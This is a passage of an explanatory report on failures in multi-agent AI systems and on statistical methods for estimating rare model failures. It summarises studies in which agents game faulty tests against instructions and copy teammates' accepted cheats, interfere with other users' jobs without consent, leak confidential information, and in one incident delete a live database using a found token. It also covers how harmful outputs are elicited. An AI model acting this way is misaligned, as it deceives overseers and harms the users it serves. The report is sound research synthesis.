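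This example comes from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Researchers identified its 14 kinds of failure by closely reading 150 records of runs, then applied the list to 1,642 runs of seven systems for building agent teams. Poor system design, which led agents to repeat steps or miss when to stop, for example, accounted for 44.2% of the failures. Breakdowns between agents accounted for 32.3%, and poor checking of the work for 23.5%. Changing one system's workflow, but not its model, raised its success rate by 9.4%. The models are now old, so the list of failures is more useful than the percentages.

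Newer models still lose information between agents, sometimes because of timing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested recent models in four simulated settings where several people share something. In one setting, each person in a group of 4, 8 or 16 has a personal assistant, and the assistants fill a shared food order or book a place to stay. One person makes a specific request, such as to eat early because of a medication schedule.

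In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent this request to the agent that placed it. But the message had entered that agent's context (the text its model was working from) in only 47–67% of those runs. In the rest, the message was still waiting when the agent checked out. Groups honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the agent had the message in its context and 19–36% of the time when it didn't.

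Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a simple software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these repeats succeeded, compared with 46% of repeats without the rule. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only one designated agent check out made almost no difference, which makes sense if the failures came from unread messages rather than from too many agents being able to check out. The success of so many repeats without the rule suggests that luck also played a large part in the original failures.

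### Errors passed on as facts

Messages that arrive on time can also be wrong. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source without being prompted. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about files, websites and permissions without checking them.

One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with typed commands. Claims like this can spread until the whole group stops trying. Another agent, working on an antitrust case, wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report, when an agent it had never contacted had the report. The agents clearly did not check habitually, although automatic labelling may have missed some exceptions among the many runs.

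Uncertainty can also get lost when agents pass work to one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. If five agents then repeat the forecast, a reader may think that five sources agree when there is only one.

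Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, to measure how many facts are lost over a long chain. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining facts each time. Because each loss is small, someone who checked only one rewrite would miss most of the damage. A current model would probably do better, and a humorous version may leave out details for good reason.

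### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, an agent's action changes what other agents do, and their response changes what the first agent does next. The danger depends on how large each round of reactions is compared with the last. A disturbance fades if each round is 80% as large as the one before, but grows almost sevenfold in 20 rounds if each is 110% as large (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7).

Speed also matters. The booksellers' programs updated their prices once a day, which gave people weeks to notice. If the programs had updated every second, the price would have gone from $135 to $24 million in under a minute.

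On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. According to Hammond and colleagues, later research found that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but didn't start it. A pause in trading gives people time to react, and Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses for other systems of agents. Pauses are less useful when stopping adds to the problem, as when robotaxis blocked one another during the San Francisco blackout.

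### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group sometimes fail to help in an emergency that any one of them would have dealt with alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in teams of agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the builders had to choose between saving lives and staying within the cost limit. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge cost $500, which put the average cost at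 $1,445 or more.

The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

Teams built programs that caught a smaller share of cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

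A second task didn't show the same pattern of better models making worse teams. The agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

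To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the records of the sepsis runs and check whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference shrank to four points after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours.

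This supports the idea that responsibility got lost, though this kind of adjustment can't prove it. The model that labelled the records also knew how each run turned out, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

The coders' behaviour was fairly reasonable. Developers train agents to keep to the job they are given, and a coder that freely rewrote other agents' work would cause other problems. But when each agent keeps to its own part, someone has to be responsible for the whole.

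In the most successful remedy, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone. On the sepsis task, appointing the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, the document alone raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably work. Neither did reviews by other agents, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

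The combination of lead and document also did best on the news task, although Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind a single agent. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, proposals from teams with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than those from a single agent.

Paliskara and colleagues saw more extreme inaction among agents that worked for different people. In one of their settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all their AI jobs. In groups of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in groups of 16 only 10% did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger groups had different jobs to run, so group size may not fully explain the drop.

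### Imitation

Agents that share their work can copy bad habits as well as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with programming problems that included a test expecting a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

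Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to imitate. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, where agents were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

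Agents seem to copy an accepted cheat both because they take the acceptance as permission and because the cheat shows them how to pass. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Catching bad work may not be enough if other agents can still read it. Nobody has yet tested whether removing it would help.

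Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent had instructions to cheat and 64 always submitted honest code. In networks where these 64 stayed silent, cheating among the remaining 191 rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while those without one did so 2% of the time.

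The 11% is about 21 agents. The original cheater had less than a third that many neighbours, so many of the early cheats can't have been copies of its work. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason those agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

The cheating did not always carry over to later problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

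Imitation also depends heavily on the model. Fourteen of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models copied cheats too, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found the opposite ranking, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came before any approval. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on a teammate's cheat, but 82% did if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

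### Correlated failure

A common defence against errors is to add more reviewers. Suppose three agents review the same work and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same errors, 10% still get through, the same as with one reviewer.

Reality probably lies between these extremes, but even a partial overlap does a lot of damage. Suppose that 5% of errors are in a blind spot that all three reviewers share, and that their other misses are independent:

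| How the reviewers' misses are related | Errors that one reviewer misses | Errors that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.1% |
| Half come from a shared blind spot | 10% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, a hundred more reviewers of the same kind would still miss 5%.

Hammond and colleagues expect correlated failures, in which several agents fail together from a shared cause, to become a serious risk. Many agents run on a handful of models, and even competing models learn from much the same data. This is an argument rather than a measurement. A tester could measure the overlap by giving two agents the same tasks and counting how often both fail on the same one. If each agent fails on 10% of the tasks and their failures are independent, both should fail on about 1%. A rate well above that would suggest either that the agents share a weakness or that some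 of the tasks are hard for any agent.

Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, yet it rejected nearly every cheat. Two agents with the same model can therefore behave very differently when they have different jobs. We shouldn't assume that they share all of their blind spots or none of them.

Agents on different models can also fail together if they influence each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecast in which mutual criticism led a group to abandon a correct minority view. A sensible precaution is to have each reviewer record a verdict before it sees the others' verdicts.

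Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, but their driving experiment shows that variety can make coordination harder. Two models with different training got in each other's way far more often than models without that training. Differences between reviewers are useful because one may catch what another misses, but a shared convention can matter more for agents that have to coordinate their actions.

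### When do teams do better?

Companies use teams of agents to divide up large jobs and work on the parts in parallel. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents working together for its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also cite Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that simulated consulting and software firms made up of agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned.

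Other research they cite is less favourable to teams. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 260 arrangements of agents and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks where each step depends on the one before. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one agent often matches a team of identical ones. Teams therefore seem most promising for work that splits into fairly separate parts.

*Worse Together* offers the most direct evidence on whether better organisation can close the gap. In each of its four settings, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table shows their results for Claude Opus 5.

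| Setting and measure | Coordinator | Team | Team with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget for AI jobs: value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator for 4 and 8 users, with a lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for software changes before a deadline: value of changes completed, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a lead, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change |
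| Full clinic: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95%, with three standing instructions to every agent |
| Shared orders and bookings: one user's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | 73% of failed runs succeeded when repeated with the unread-message rule |

No remedy worked in every setting. Having a lead helped the agents share out the budget but not place the food orders. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the priorities. The clinic's agents mostly needed to be told to give urgent patients a same-day appointment, rather than offer a later date or suggest that they go elsewhere.

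More communication didn't always help either. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other but still had shared patient notes succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could message. In the budget setting, where agents had no shared notes, Opus 5 teams that couldn't message achieved only 7% of the maximum.

The coordinators in these comparisons seem not to have received the same extra instructions as the teams, and a rule such as "book urgent patients today" would presumably help them too, so the comparisons don't show that a well-run team beats a coordinator. Srinivasan and colleagues addressed this problem by also testing single agents with added safety instructions. On the sepsis task, their best teams reached the range of the single agents, so a team can be about as safe as one agent, but this takes deliberate organisation.

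### Agents with different owners

Almost all these remedies require somebody in charge. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but it can't appoint one for its suppliers' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them.
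- Several organisations use a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
- Agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

An organisation controls less of what could go wrong in each situation than in the one before. The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* belong to the first situation. *Worse Together* is closer to the second, because each agent serves a different user on a shared platform, though the researchers still set up everything.

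Shekkizhar and colleagues came closest to simulating agents with separate owners. They gave each agent its own isolated computer, private files and instructions, and let the agents communicate only by message. Many of the same failures appeared, including unchecked claims and records that didn't match. This is decent evidence that the same mechanisms operate between agents with different owners, since a late message or a false report can do harm regardless of who owns the agents.

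The researchers designed the scenarios to expose problems, for example by setting conflicting goals or making something scarce, so real agents may fail much less often. But real agents may also meet counterparts that are less well made or less honest, which could make failures more common. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only to show which failures occur, not how often.

Success is also harder to define when agents have different owners. In one negotiation, a customer's agent and a supplier's agent agreed on a $24,000 credit for poor service. The deal passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the problem. In the shared-budget setting of *Worse Together*, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had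 higher total scores, even though the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk were worse off. Testers therefore need to score the result for each party as well as for the group.

The platforms where agents interact can provide some protection. A booking site could require every agent, whoever owns it, to read its messages before paying. In one of the simulated markets, a sealed-bid auction that always went to the highest authorised bid kept dishonest buyers from winning without anyone having to identify them.

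Testing real agents together is harder. Fifty companies' agents form 1,225 possible pairs. If every company updates its agent once a month and retests it with each of the other 49, that makes 2,450 tests a month, not counting tests of three agents together. Companies also have good reasons to keep their instructions and data from competitors. Live trials such as Agents of Chaos let agents interact under more realistic conditions, but only a few at a time.

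A company can still test its own agent against a range of imitation partners, including some that react to what it does. For example, bordeebook could easily have tested its program against an imitation rival that always charged slightly less, and it would have seen the price double in three rounds.

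## What can a limited number of tests say about rare failures?

Suppose a company tests its agent on 1,000 varied tasks, some with simulated partners, and nothing goes wrong. The agent may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for 1,000 runs to show it. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result.

### When nothing fails

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. The usual convention is to find the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

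(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

If a test of n runs produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

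| Clean runs | Highest failure rate left open | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. A developer may have good reasons to think it is, for example that the agent has no access to anything it could damage, but a test with no failures can't provide those reasons by itself.

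The limit covers all kinds of failure together, including kinds that nobody has thought of, provided that the testers would recognise a failure when they saw one. This helps when an agent has a thousand different faults that are each very rare. But N should count only independent runs. In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, each agent attempted 26 tasks five times each, for a total of 130 ordinary runs. Suppose an agent had no severe breach in any of them. If severe breaches occur purely by chance, all 130 runs count and the limit is 2.3%. If they depend entirely on the task, repeating a task adds no information, so N is 26 and the limit is about 11%.

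Repairs can also reduce the number of runs that count. Suppose an agent fails on run 600, its developers fix the fault, and the next 400 runs are clean. The current version has passed only 400 runs, which does not rule out a failure rate of 0.75%. The developers can add the earlier runs only if they are confident that the repair changed nothing else. Waymo's August 2025 update showed that changing one behaviour can break another.

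### How far would a car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. It concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably the cars avoid deaths and injuries.

The lowest of these figures comes from the rule of three. In the United States, crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles of human driving. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from RAND's analysis. Autonomous cars would have to drive that far without a death to show only that they are probably no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover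 the distance.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing about 96 events. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. When RAND published its report, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles, and Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

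Ten years later, Waymo has come close to the 275 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million driverless miles and 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Waymo accumulated those miles over many versions of its software, and largely by carrying the public. RAND's argument about what a developer could show before release has therefore held up well.

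Measuring how often more common events happen takes far less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, Waymo would have roughly 64 crashes and human drivers 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance. But at the human rate, we would expect only about half a death in the same 50 million miles, so a record of no deaths would be very weak evidence of a lower death rate.

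### Forecasting from near-failures

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Because a language model's output is partly random, a tester can recover some of this information by giving the model the same input many times and recording how often it fails.

Small failure probabilities are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests that they should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

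Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test input makes the model fail.
2. Convert each probability to a risk score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against how rare it is. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score is roughly what one input in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest is what one in 100 exceeds.
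4. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to rarer inputs.

Suppose the worst of 100 inputs scores −1.5 and the worst of 1,000 scores −1.0. The tenfold increase in inputs raised the worst score by 0.5. If we extrapolate in a straight line, we assume that every further tenfold increase will raise it by another 0.5.

| Number of inputs | Worst score | Probability that the worst input causes a failure |
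|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 (measured) | 1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 (measured) | 7% |
| 10,000 | −0.5 (forecast) | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0 (forecast) | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 (forecast) | 55% |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 inputs once could easily have seen no failures. The scores would still have shown that the worst input found so far was getting worse as the test grew.

In symbols, let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. The line is

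log S(ψ) = aψ + b

and in the example a is about −4.6 and b about −11.5. The score that one input in n exceeds is the one for which S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.5, so the score is 0.

The score uses a double logarithm. The first logarithm puts failure probabilities, which can differ by factors of billions, on a manageable scale. The second lets the score rise without limit while the probability stays below 100%. A simpler rule would multiply the worst probability by six for each further tenfold increase in inputs, because it grew about sixfold from 100 inputs to 1,000. That rule would give a probability of more than 200% by 100,000 inputs.

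The argument for using a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the log of the share of values above a threshold falls in nearly a straight line as the threshold rises, once the threshold is high enough. For other distributions it curves, and ten points are seldom enough to distinguish the two cases.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

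Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. In the main experiments, they generated requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to make each forecast and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. This matters because a forecast that is too low leads a developer to underestimate the risk.

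The average error of the straight-line method was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, with 86% of those from 900 requests to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

In most of these experiments, the failure was one particular harmful sentence, whose probability a computer can calculate without sampling any answers, but real failures can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and looked anywhere in them for a word that indicated failure. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would fail more than half the time.

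In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked each assistant multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would shut it down temporarily. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On the questions that matter most, where no assistant in the test had favoured the bad choice, the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points. A model may also act differently at work than it does when choosing between two options.

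### Making failures common on purpose

If a system has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on an input, a tester needs to run that input tens of thousands of times to estimate the chance. Importance sampling requires fewer runs. The tester alters the system so that it fails more often, then adjusts the failure count to correct for the alteration.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces an output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. The tester samples k outputs from the altered model, and h(x) is 1 if an output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimated failure rate of the original model is

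(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Each output has weight p/q. If the altered model produces a failure 1,000 times as often as the original would, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000, and the altered model fails one time in ten, with every kind of failure made 1,000 times more likely. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be failures, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The typical error is about 13% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need around 555,000 runs to be as precise, and 500 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of showing no failures.

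That is the ideal case, with equal weights. Angell and colleagues created altered versions of five models by adjusting their internal activity during text generation, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked on small sets of ordinary but leading questions, for failures that need no hostile user, such as flattery or making up facts.

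The models were small, mostly one to eight billion parameters, and each gave one reply to one message. The method requires access to a model's inner workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, leaving out requests for which those samples contained no failure. By the rule of three, 10,000 samples without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%, so the comparison is a weak check on estimates far below that.

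Unequal weights cause a more serious problem. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the altered model exaggerates the first but leaves the second unchanged. A test of 500 samples will nearly always contain many examples of the first failure and none of the second, so the estimate will be half the true rate, and the developer won't be able to tell this from the data. In about one test in 40, the second failure will appear with a weight of about 1, and the estimate will jump to about 20 times the true rate. The estimates are right on average over many tests, but a developer who runs only one test can't rely on its estimate being close to the true rate.

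Even an accurate estimate applies only to the exact input tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick anyone. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester therefore also needs to know how often people use each wording. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), estimates of how often models write far too much or get stuck repeating themselves likewise varied substantially with the assumed mixture of prompts.

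### Kinds of input that the test never contained

Forecasts can fail even when the test inputs come from the same mixture as the deployment inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method of Jones and colleagues on 85,601 real user messages labelled toxic in a public dataset. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters and based each forecast on 44 messages.

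For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest too low, the true probability for the worst message was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently better or worse.

In a test of 44 messages, the ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of the data, which is too large a share to count as a tail. Larger tests also gave inaccurate forecasts. For a similar score on the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for ten times as many inputs were too low on average from 1,000 messages, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. Forecasts of some other scores, such as the length of the reply, were also too high on average, possibly because those scores have a ceiling and the forecast line continues past it. Because the size and direction of the error vary, a developer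 can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin.

More data of the same sort doesn't always help, whatever the method of extrapolation. In the earlier example, the worst of 1,000 inputs has a 7% chance of causing a failure, and the line gives 37% for the worst of 100,000. The inputs in deployment might all be like those in the test, or one in 10,000 might be of a different kind that causes a failure 90% of the time.

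A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous kind (0.9999^1000). If it contains none, the testers have the same data in both versions and must make the same forecast. That forecast, 37%, may be about right in the first version, but it is badly wrong in the second, where a deployment of 100,000 inputs will include about ten of the dangerous kind. Better curve-fitting can't distinguish the two versions, because the scores of the common inputs contain no information about the rare ones.

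Uber's test car is a rough physical analogy. Its scores from thousands of encounters with people at crosswalks would have been little evidence of how it would handle someone crossing mid-block, because its software could not assign that person the goal of crossing.

By the rule of three, a particular kind of input that never appears in a sample of 1,000 probably makes up less than 0.3% of all inputs. A deployment that handles 100,000 inputs could still include almost 300 of that kind.

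The problem is worse if the test and the deployment also come from different mixtures. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two mixtures can be nearly identical by two standard measures of statistical similarity and still differ by any amount in their worst scores, given a large enough deployment. Those measures mostly reflect common inputs, so a developer who checks that the test data resemble the real data has not checked the rare inputs that produce the worst scores.

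### Changing the model to suit the forecast

If no forecaster can predict the rare scores from the common ones, one option is to change the model until the two are related. Schwarzer and Niekum do this by repeating three steps:

1. Split a large collection of inputs at random into a small part, which stands in for the test, and a large part, which stands in for deployment.
2. Forecast the highest scores in the large part from those in the small part.
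3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the error of the forecast.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, because raising the real risk brings it closer to a forecast that was too high. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore adjusts a score only when the adjustment would lower it.

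They tested it on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About one message in 300 was an especially effective attempt to extract the password, so a test of 44 messages usually contained none, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary training to keep the password secret reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely.

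The model might have learned to leak the password later in its reply, where the risk score would not register it. An audit with a larger model and a stricter version of the game examined 8,064 longer replies per model. The original model leaked the password 388 times, and the trained models never did.

On the toxic messages, the main method made the models reply mostly with strings of asterisks. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets of messages.

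The training examples in the password game included the dangerous kind of message, even though the small test sets usually didn't. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of input that had appeared in training. Their method can make a forecast reliable for a rare situation that the developers know about and can produce in training. There is no evidence yet that it helps with the harder problem of situations that nobody has thought of.

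### What carries over to agents

Most of these results are about models that give one reply to one message. The rule of three and the forecasting method both treat each test as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, but an agent's steps are not independent, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next.

If the tester counts whole runs, the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, provided that each run starts fresh from a representative situation. A thousand runs of 50 steps each without a failure therefore count as 1,000 tests, not 50,000, and rule out failure rates above 0.3% per run.

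However, counting whole runs takes a lot of computing. The long command-line tasks described earlier took agents 89 minutes on average, so running 1,000 such tasks 100 times each would take about 17 years of computer time. Testers could split the work across many machines, but few could afford that much computing. Even then, 100 runs of a task can't measure a failure probability much below 1%.

Importance sampling could in principle reduce the number of runs needed, but its estimates become less stable as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose an altered agent is 5% more likely than the original to take each of the 100 actions in one run, and 5% less likely to take each of the 100 actions in another. The first run has a weight of about 0.008 and the second about 169, so the second counts for more than 20,000 runs like the first.

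*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this problem. It trains the altered model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it at each step for differing too much from the original. For simple events with a probability below one in ten million, such as particular pieces of text appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller of two models, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true value.

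These results are impressive for events as rare as one in a billion, but the two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and neither used tools. Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could establish separately. They also acknowledge that stable weights among the failures a tester has seen can't prove that the test hasn't missed others.

A different approach divides a rare disaster into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose an agent could delete a live database, as happened at PocketOS, after running into a login problem. It has a login problem in one task out of 10, looks for another access token in one out of 20 of those cases, and uses the token to delete something in one out of 50 of those. The overall chance of a deletion is then one in 10,000 tasks. A tester could run 1,000 ordinary tasks, 1,000 that start at the login problem and 1,000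 that start after the agent has found a token, and would see about 100 login problems, 50 searches for a token and 20 deletions. If all 3,000 runs were ordinary tasks, the tester would most likely see no deletions.

Engineers have used this idea, called subset simulation, for more than two decades to study how structures fail. Someone has to define the intermediate steps, and the method measures only failures that pass through those steps. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn the steps from data instead, to estimate how often a chat model breaks its rules per turn of conversation. On a far simpler problem, misreading handwritten digits, it reduced the error by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with the older method.

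People's responses add another unknown. Angell and colleagues propose a formula for conversations that multiplies the weights of the model's replies and uses a simulated user to supply the other side. The user's own probabilities cancel out because the same simulated user talks to both the original and the altered model. This makes the formula quite practical, but the result describes failures with that simulated user, and they have not yet tested the formula. In a test with real tools, an altered agent that fails one time in ten actually deletes files or sends messages, so it must work on isolated copies.

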